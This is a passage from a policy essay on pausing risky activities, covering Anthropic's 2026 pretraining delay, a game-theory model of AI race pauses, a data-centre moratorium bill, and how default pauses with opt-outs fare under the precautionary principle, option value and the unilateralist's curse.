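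The criticism is mostly right about the pause. Anthropic removed the obligation, in its own words, "before we reach these higher levels", where it would have been most likely to apply. The company had always reserved the right to revise its policy, and it did so openly, publishing its reasons. The policy required only that the board approve such a change, after consulting a trust set up to oversee the company's mission. Nobody outside the company had the right to object that members of the whaling commission have.

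The old policy was still useful. Anthropic says the policy pushed it to build filters against weapons-related requests, and the company put its level 3 safeguards in place in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first version. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, such frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. But a law that makes a company publish a safety framework does not stop the company from deleting the framework's promise to pause.

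In a report published the day before Anthropic's June statement, OpenAI argued that "democratic governments — not private companies acting alone" must ultimately set the rules and safeguards. That is a reasonable view of who has the authority to stop an industry, but it means that development continues by default until governments use that authority.

### The delay of November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the main stage of training, for its next model from November to January. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights (the learned settings a thief would need) and to improve its alignment (how well it behaves as people intend). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage saying that no incident prompted the decision.

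Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the delay will last at least six weeks, and that Anthropic may extend it if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. Anthropic will judge that progress itself, much as Amazon alone decided how long to keep facial recognition from the police. It has also moved dozens of technical staff into safety and security work and is moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models.

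The pause covers only one stage of work on one model at one company, and Amodei rejects a broader one. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build AI first and its benefits are great. He does want development to slow down. He proposes a law that would block the training or release of models above certain levels of capability unless safety has kept up, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). The proposal is close to what Anthropic promised in 2023, but it would also bind Anthropic's competitors.

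He also wants companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try waiting 14 days. The shorter wait limits what Anthropic could lose to competitors, but may leave too little time to find a subtle fault in a model.

Amodei considers a six-week delay substantial because American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. Yet Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement. This is only weak evidence that investors will reward caution, because the company had been listed for less than two weeks and rumours of a breakthrough in breaking encryption had circulated over the weekend. Still, the delay is a small counterexample to the idea that competition prevents a leading company from waiting at all.

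### When a state would choose to pause

States face a similar problem. Roussel and colleagues use game theory, the mathematics of strategic choices, to work out when a purely self-interested state would pause. Two of the seven researchers are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium, but the model is simple enough for readers to check.

Two states, a leader and a laggard, each choose once between racing and pausing. A state that races moves faster, but if it wins, it has a 15 percent chance of losing control of what it has built. A state that pauses takes every precaution and runs no such risk. There are three possible payoffs:

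- Winning safely is worth 1.
- Losing to a rival that stays in control is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. If the winner takes everything, *W* is 1 and the loser gets nothing.
- A loss of control costs both states *C*, whoever caused it. *C* can be greater than 1, since extinction would be worse than victory is good.

The chance of winning depends on the size of the lead and on the uncertainty of the technology, *σ*. If two equal rivals are in a winner-takes-all race and *σ* is fairly low, at 0.1, pausing gives each an even chance and is worth 0.5. If one of them cheats and races, its chance of winning rises to about 82 percent, and its expected payoff is 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*). That is less than 0.5 once *C* exceeds about 1.6, so neither state then gains by being the first to break the pause.

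The general condition for a stable pause is

*C* ≥ *W* × (1 − e^(−*B*)) × *P* / (1 − *s*) − 1

Here *s* is the chance that a racing state stays in control if it wins, which is 0.85 in the example. *B* is (1 − *s*)/*σ*, the boost from racing, and *P* is the leader's chance of winning when both states make the same choice. This condition is for the laggard. The leader's condition is easier to meet because the leader has less to gain from cheating.

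For equal rivals, the paper's formulas give these thresholds:

| Assumptions | Each state keeps to a joint pause if *C* is at least | Each state pauses even if its rival races if *C* is at least |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes everything, *σ* = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes everything, *σ* = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Loser keeps 30 percent, *σ* = 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Between the two thresholds, a state wants to pause only if it expects its rival to pause too, a situation Roussel and colleagues call "Trust". Below the lower threshold, both states race ("Preemption"). Above the upper one, both pause regardless of what they expect the other to do ("Safe Harmony"). In a fourth situation, "Subversion", the leader pauses because it fears disaster, while the laggard races to catch up.

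A bigger lead makes a joint pause harder to keep. If the leader would win four times in five, it would keep to the pause at almost any value of *C*, but the laggard would do so only if *C* were at least 3.1. Equal rivals are therefore the easiest to hold to a joint pause, though they are also the most likely to keep racing once both have started.

The results are sensitive to the assumed 15 percent risk, which the researchers base on surveys of AI experts. If a government puts the risk at 5 percent, the first threshold in the table rises from 1.6 to 2.9. A sceptical government might therefore race even if it agreed about how bad a disaster would be.

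The model's greatest weakness is its definition of a pause. Two states that pause in the model can still build superintelligence, only more slowly and without risk, and one of them still wins the prize. Under the prohibition that the institute wants, nobody would win it until scientists and the public agreed. The model therefore supports developing AI carefully by mutual agreement better than it supports stopping altogether.

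Roussel and colleagues think that governments increasingly fear a loss of control, which would raise *C* and make a pause more likely. Most of their evidence comes from 2023 and 2024. Anthropic's account of Washington in February 2026 is evidence against this view. But pressure for restraint grew again later that year, and in his November essay Amodei welcomed a new hotline between the United States and China for reporting AI incidents.

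### Would rivals simply take the lead?

The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, objected to the 2025 statement, arguing that a moratorium in one country would "hand an enormous advantage to China". According to Roussel and colleagues, the institute pointed out that Alibaba's head, Eddie Wu, announced a plan for superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment, shortly after the statement appeared.

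The model largely supports this objection to a pause by one country. In the first row of the table, a state would stop alone only if disaster were almost nine times as bad as victory is good. The objection is much weaker against a joint pause, as long as each side can tell whether the other is keeping to it.

In June Anthropic warned that "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos", according to Quartz (2026), and that whoever secretly carried on could inherit the lead. It concluded that well-resourced laboratories in several countries would have to stop on the same terms and verify one another's compliance. Trust among colleagues is not enough, because an AI laboratory that cheats might gain a lead that its rivals never close, whereas a geneticist who cheated during the 1974 pause might have published a paper first.

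American companies also face a legal obstacle, because competitors who agree to hold back a product can look like a cartel. In September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI amounted to an illegal agreement. The Associated Press reported that Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said safety work didn't need to wait for one. Whether or not the suit succeeds, it gives companies a reason to delay alone, as Anthropic did in November, or to ask for a law that slows all of them.

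### Stopping the buildings

Data centres are much harder to hide than training runs, so they are an obvious target for anyone who wants an enforceable pause. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate on 25 March 2026, would halt the construction of new data centres across the country until Congress protects the public from the dangers of AI. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez joined him in announcing it.

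Gizmodo reports that the bill covers facilities that develop or run AI models at scale, and those that can draw more than 20 megawatts and use high-performance server racks or liquid cooling. It would stop upgrades as well as new construction, but existing centres could keep operating. The bill is too narrow to control the most dangerous models, because a company could still train a more powerful model on the computers it already had. It is also too broad, because a hospital might have to wait for computing power that posed no danger to anyone.

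The moratorium would also be difficult to end. It would last until Congress passed a law that "expressly terminates" it, according to the text quoted by the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. Even a strict AI safety law would leave the moratorium in force unless it expressly ended it. A minority opposed to data centres could keep the pause going if it had enough votes to block a bill in the Senate, as a minority has done with whaling. Supporters might regard this as an advantage, since it would give the industry a strong reason to accept regulation.

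Many local governments were considering temporary restrictions on data centres by the spring of 2026, according to Gizmodo, and residents' concerns included energy and water use and strain on the power grid. In 2025 Microsoft and Google withdrew a proposed project after local opposition.

A county's questions are easier to settle than those in the federal bill. Engineers can measure whether the wells and power lines could supply a new site, and the county can then approve the project, with or without conditions, or refuse it. If the developer builds in the next county instead, the first county has still protected its own water but has not reduced the country's computing power. A local pause therefore does little to slow AI unless many places adopt one at once.

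## Should a body pause by default and let its members opt out?

A body whose members disagree about a new activity could adopt a default pause with opt-outs. The activity would stop everywhere until the body allowed it, but any member group could decide for itself to continue within its own area.

The 2019 proposal on embryo editing had this form, with conditions attached. So did the whaling moratorium, with none.

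### Four designs

| Design | A member that does nothing | A member that disagrees | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission by default, with an opt-out into a pause | May go ahead | Stops the activity at home | GM crops in the European Union since 2015 |
| Pause by default, with an opt-out into use | Must wait | Allows the activity at home | Commercial whaling |
| One binding rule | Follows the rule | Complies, or leaves the body | The European Union's new rule for the simplest gene-edited plants |
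| No common rule | Does as it likes | Has nothing to leave | AI-written text across Wikipedia's language editions |

Three of these designs would lead to the same result if every member knew what it wanted and could switch without effort or expense. Members that wanted the activity would have it, and the rest would not. Only the binding rule would force a member to act against its own judgement.

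Some members never decide, and switching from the default takes votes, paperwork and time. A default pause is therefore justified only if undecided members are better off waiting and those who want to go ahead should bear the trouble of switching.

### Who has to make the case

A default pause moves the burden of proof from worried members, who would otherwise have to show that an activity is dangerous, to keen members, who have to show that it is safe enough, at least to their own voters or boards. Keen members usually know more about the activity and expect to gain from it, so they are better placed to produce the evidence.

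Environmental lawyers have argued about this burden for decades under the name of the precautionary principle. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* sets out several versions. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed only that a lack of full certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against serious or irreversible damage. Under a much stricter version, "the activities should not proceed" when people do not fully understand the possible harms.

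In *The Paralyzing Principle*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2002) accepts weak versions of the precautionary principle as sensible. He objects to strict versions because stopping an activity can also cause harm. A health ministry that blocks a vaccine until it fully understands the side effects may not know how many people the disease will kill in the meantime. A strict principle would therefore forbid both approving the vaccine and blocking it.

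This objection applies less to a default pause with opt-outs, because a member that fears the disease more than the vaccine can go ahead, but only if it can meet the conditions for opting out. If a member has to prove something that nobody can know, as QEMU's contributors had to do about copyright, it cannot opt out in practice.

### What a year of waiting is worth

Arrow and Fisher gave the economic argument for waiting in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). Suppose a government can build on a wilderness now or later. Building can't be undone, so if the government builds now, it can't act on later evidence that the land was worth preserving. If it waits, it can still build after learning that the land is worth little as wilderness. Being able to use what it learns gives waiting an extra value, which economists call quasi-option value.

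A simple example shows how large that value might be. A year's use of a new technique is worth 10 to a body, but the technique has a 5 percent chance of being dangerous, in which case starting it causes an irreversible loss of 300. The expected loss is 5 percent of 300, or 15. The body could instead spend a year studying the technique and start only if the study finds no danger.

| Chance that the study finds a real danger | Expected loss avoided | Benefit given up | Net gain from waiting |
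|---|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| 67 percent | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 50 percent | 7.5 | 10 | −2.5 |
| 0 percent | 0 | 10 | −10 |

The same risk justifies a pause only if the pause includes a good study. The last row matches a warning in the OECD's *Quasi-option value* that delay gains nothing if nobody can resolve the uncertainty.

A second year of pausing is harder to justify than the first. If a study that catches half of all dangers finds nothing, the chance of danger falls from 5 percent to about 2.6 percent. Another year with an equally good, independent study would avoid an expected loss of only about 3.8, while again causing a loss of 10.

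The example assumes that the benefits will remain after a year. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* points out that delay often reduces them and sometimes permanently ends an opportunity. It also treats reversibility as a matter of degree. A ministry can cancel a chatbot contract more easily than a government can remove a released organism.

The figure of 300 also obscures the two meanings of "irreversible" that Sunstein (2008) separates in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*. One is the loss of flexibility that Arrow and Fisher had in mind. The other is the loss of something distinctive, such as a species, which people may refuse to weigh against money at all. More precise calculations will not settle a dispute between members who disagree about whether such a loss can be weighed against money.

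A pause also withholds benefits from particular people, such as patients waiting for a drug or canola growers losing part of a harvest. Opt-outs help some of them, because a member with an urgent need does not have to wait for the others to agree. But opt-outs do not help a patient in a cautious member's jurisdiction unless that patient can travel.

### How firmly defaults hold

If members usually keep the rule they start under, the default will decide many cases. In a 2003 experiment, the behavioural scientists Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people online to imagine that they had just moved to a new state. Of those told that residents were organ donors only if they signed up, 42 percent agreed to donate. Of those told that residents were donors unless they declined, 82 percent remained donors. A third group had to choose without a default, and 79 percent agreed to donate.

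The third group's answers suggest that most of those who stayed non-donors under the first rule would have agreed if they had been made to choose. A default pause could similarly keep members away from an activity they would allow if they had to decide.

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 sets of results from 73,675 people. When there were two options, making one the default raised the share of people who chose it by about 27 percentage points on average. The effect was clear in 46 sets, absent or uncertain in ten, and reversed in two. Defaults had a larger effect when people saw them as a recommendation or as the status quo, and people are likely to see an official pause as both.

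These averages need some caution. Bakdash and Marusich, in *Left-truncated effects and overestimated meta-analytic means*, reanalysed a wider collection of studies on nudges, which are changes in how a choice is presented. They concluded that journals' preference for positive results had probably inflated the average effect. Jachimowicz and colleagues checked default studies for this bias and did not find it. But Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) makes a more basic objection, that an average over very different studies does not show the effect of a particular measure.

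Time to think may matter most for organisations, because parliaments and project councils often take months to decide. In the experiments in *The Limits of Defaults*, a default had little or no advantage when people took longer to decide.

Even so, governments seem to stay with defaults. In *Treaty Options*, Galbraith (2013) studied how states respond when a treaty lets them choose whether to accept part of it, such as the authority of the International Court of Justice to settle disputes under the treaty. Only 5 percent of states accepted the court's authority where they had to opt in, according to van Aaken in *Behavioral International Law and Economics*. Where they could opt out by entering a reservation when they joined, 95 percent accepted it. Hyvarinen, in *Why legal form matters at international climate negotiations*, adds that 80 percent accepted it where the treaty contained an explicit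 opt-out clause.

The treaties probably differed in other ways, and van Aaken warns that findings about individuals may not carry over to states. Even so, the gap between 5 and 80 percent is too wide to dismiss. Defaults probably hold best among members that care little about the issue. Many European voters disliked GM crops, and when their governments could opt out of growing them, 19 of 28 did.

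A default also changes formal status more than behaviour. In Johnson and Goldstein's European data, the share of people who counted as willing donors was nearly 60 percentage points higher in countries that presumed consent, but they estimated that presumed consent raised actual donations by only about 16 percent. *Does changing defaults save lives* (2019), a review of later evidence, describes presumed consent as one factor among many and recommends that governments invest in the hospital services that recover organs. A body that declares a pause likewise has to check whether its members have stopped the work.

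### What the other members gain from an opt-out

Members that opt out can supply the evidence that a pause needs. Suppose ten members share the technique in the earlier example. Each member that uses it for a year gains 1, but loses 30 if it turns out to be dangerous. The danger is the same for all of them and would become apparent within the year.

If one member goes first instead of everyone starting at once, the body gives up 9 in benefits but avoids an expected loss of 13.5. The net gain of 4.5 is almost as large as the gain from the perfect study, and much larger than the gain from the study that misses half of all dangers. South Australia gained in this way from Victoria's experience with GM canola.

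The first member, however, gains 1 and faces an expected loss of 1.5, so a member that shared the others' estimates would not volunteer. The members that do volunteer will be those with the most to gain or the least fear of the risk, so their results may not apply to everyone. For example, a hospital with excellent laboratories may be able to use a technique safely when a smaller hospital could not.

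Opt-outs can also keep dissenters inside the body. Helfer (2005), in *Exiting Treaties*, notes that clauses letting states withdraw are pervasive in international agreements. These clauses work like insurance, since a government risks less by signing if it can leave a bad agreement. An opt-out offers similar protection while the member keeps its seat and its other obligations. Norway has stayed in the whaling commission on these terms.

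### The unilateralist's curse

If the members most likely to opt out are the most optimistic, some of them will be wrong. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) analyse situations in which any one member of a group can act for all, and compare the problem to the winner's curse at auctions. Armstrong (2016) explains in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that the winning bidder may have paid too much, because everyone else thought the item was worth less.

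Suppose an activity does more harm than good, and each member has a probability *p* of judging otherwise and opting out. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of *N* members wrongly opts out is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If *p* is 5 percent, each member judges correctly 95 percent of the time. The chance that ten members all judge correctly is about 60 percent (0.95^10), so the chance of at least one wrong opt-out is about 40 percent. With 27 members, the present size of the European Union, it is 75 percent.

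Each member in this calculation wants what is best for all and is usually right, but the group can still go wrong because the most favourable estimate decides. If the ten members voted and abided by the majority, at least six would have to make the same mistake for the group to go wrong, and the chance of that is about three in a million.

Real members read the same studies and listen to the same experts, so their errors are not independent. This makes a lone mistake less likely than the formula would give, and a mistaken majority much more likely. Voting is still safer, but by a smaller margin.

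Bostrom and colleagues also suggest that members restrain themselves. In their model, the true value of an activity varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and so does the error in each estimate. A sole decision-maker should go ahead on any estimate above zero. If two members can each go ahead without the other's agreement, both should wait for an estimate above 0.54. With four such members, the threshold rises to 1. So a member that is the only one wanting to proceed should treat that as a reason for doubt.

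The forum essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* replies that history favours people who acted alone, and says that Bostrom and colleagues concede this. Bostrom and colleagues accept only that it is unclear whether universal conformity would have improved history. They give the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War when most colleagues with access would presumably have disapproved. But they suspect that people remember the successes of lone actors better than the failures. Their own list of lone actors includes Thomas Austin, who released rabbits in Australia in 1859 because he thought a few could do little harm.

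### Unanimity makes the opposite mistake

A body can avoid the curse by keeping its pause until every member agrees to lift it, but it then risks blocking an activity worth allowing. If each of ten members has an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly opposing such an activity, there is a 40 percent chance that at least one will block it. With 27 members, the chance is again 75 percent.

Bostrom and colleagues treat the problem of one member acting alone and the problem of one member blocking the others as mathematically equivalent. Their example of blocking is the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. In the council's early years, the Soviet Union often used its veto to keep new countries out of the United Nations.

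If members can opt out of a pause, those that want to proceed can do so without a vote, so no other member can veto them. But this raises the risk that a member proceeds by mistake. Lifting the pause by majority vote reduces the need for opt-outs, and so reduces that risk, without letting any one member block the decision.

### Where the harm lands

Whether a body can tolerate mistaken opt-outs depends mainly on who they harm. In the example with ten members, a member that opted out by mistake would lose only its own 30, and the other nine would learn from it.

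Now suppose that a single user could cause the full loss of 300 for everyone, as an escaped virus might. One opt-out would then have a benefit of 1 and an expected loss of 15. The evidence would arrive too late to help anyone. A 40 percent chance that some member goes ahead would defeat the purpose of the pause.

Before it grants a right to opt out, a body can therefore apply a spillover test, which asks how the other members would be affected if the activity went wrong in one of them, and whether they could stop or undo the harm.

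- **The harm stays with the member, and is hard to undo.** A default pause with opt-outs fits well. Undecided members wait, and those that go first risk only their own losses.
- **The harm stays with the member, and is easy to undo.** Permission by default is usually better, because waiting protects little. A school that dislikes a new timetable can drop it next term.
- **The harm spreads.** A binding rule fits better, with exemptions that the whole body grants. A member deciding alone has too little reason to count its neighbours' losses.

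Many activities can harm both the member who allows them and others. Reviewing AI-written code, for example, takes up the maintainer's own time, but any copied code in it affects everyone. A body can let each member decide whether to take on the reviewing and keep a common rule on copied code.

If a project's harm can spread, the people it could reach have a better claim to a vote than those able to carry it out. Bostrom and colleagues imagine three parties able to carry out a project that would affect millions of others. Two of the three favour it, so a vote among them would approve it, even though almost everyone else thinks it harmful. They also point out that some parties may lack the means to act only because they rejected the idea long ago, so a vote limited to those with the means favours enthusiasts.

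By this test, a default pause with an opt-out suits an activity only if the possible loss is hard to reverse and falls mostly on the member that takes the risk, and if somebody can learn about that loss while the other members wait.

### Conditions for leaving the pause

Harm seldom stays entirely within one member, so a right to opt out usually needs conditions. Each condition addresses a particular objection, and most have drawbacks.

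One objection is that the first member to leave will lead others to follow. Herzog and Parson explain that a collective pause can work where lone restraint fails, because a member that stops alone falls behind those that carry on. Once someone leaves, the remaining members face the same pressure. But they may also follow because they have learned that the activity is safe, which is what the pause was for. The body could distinguish these motives by asking whether the second member would still want to go ahead if the first one stopped.

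A notice period gives other members time to object, prepare or negotiate a joint response. It works badly in a race, because rivals can spend the same months getting ready to start. The body could instead let only one or two members leave at a time and make the rest wait for their results. Members can tolerate this if going first brings little lasting advantage, but AI companies would be hard to persuade because they fear falling behind for good.

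To guard against mistaken optimism, the body can instead require a member to publish its reasons and reply to the other members' objections before it opts out. A determined member can write whatever it likes, but it will at least have to consider why nobody else has reached the same conclusion.

Requiring a second member to agree gives more protection. With ten members and a 5 percent error rate, the chance that at least two make the same mistake is about 9 percent, compared with a 40 percent chance that at least one does. In a body of 27 it is still 39 percent, and four members would have to agree to bring it below 5 percent. These figures also assume independent errors, so a second member who merely repeats the first's reasoning adds little protection.

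Members that opt out may not admit to failures, and the body learns nothing from an opt-out if they don't. Virginia required police to report their use of facial recognition, yet reviewers found departments that had used it and reported nothing. A reporting duty therefore needs an automatic penalty. For example, an opt-out could lapse unless the member files its results each year and lets outsiders inspect them.

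If some harm reaches the neighbours, the body can make the member that opted out pay for it. Western Australia had no such rule when GM canola blew onto an organic farm, and the organic farmer bore the loss. Compensation cannot repair an irreversible loss shared by everyone, so it does not justify an opt-out that fails the spillover test.

Another fear is that a temporary pause will become permanent. Herzog and Parson observe that a long pause can come to be accepted as the norm without anyone formally agreeing to keep it. They suggest that a pause on climate engineering last perhaps ten years at first, and that the terms of any renewal reflect what people have learned.

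Switzerland's repeated extensions show that setting an end date does not guarantee that a pause will end. A better rule would allow a renewal only if the body names the question it still needs to answer, who will study it, and why the next study is likely to find what the last one missed. In the worked example, repeating a study that misses half of all dangers would not justify a second year of pause.

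Opt-outs can have expiry dates too, so that a member has to decide again once it has results. The term must be long enough to make starting worthwhile. If it is too short, only members that would have gone ahead regardless will opt out, and the body will learn little from them.

A body can also add so many conditions to an opt-out that its members lose the right to leave. South Australia's councils could apply to stay free of GM crops, but the minister refused every application. An opt-out is real only if members can meet its conditions without asking for permission. If one member's leaving would harm the others so much that they need the power to refuse it, the body should grant exemptions instead and say openly that members cannot opt out.
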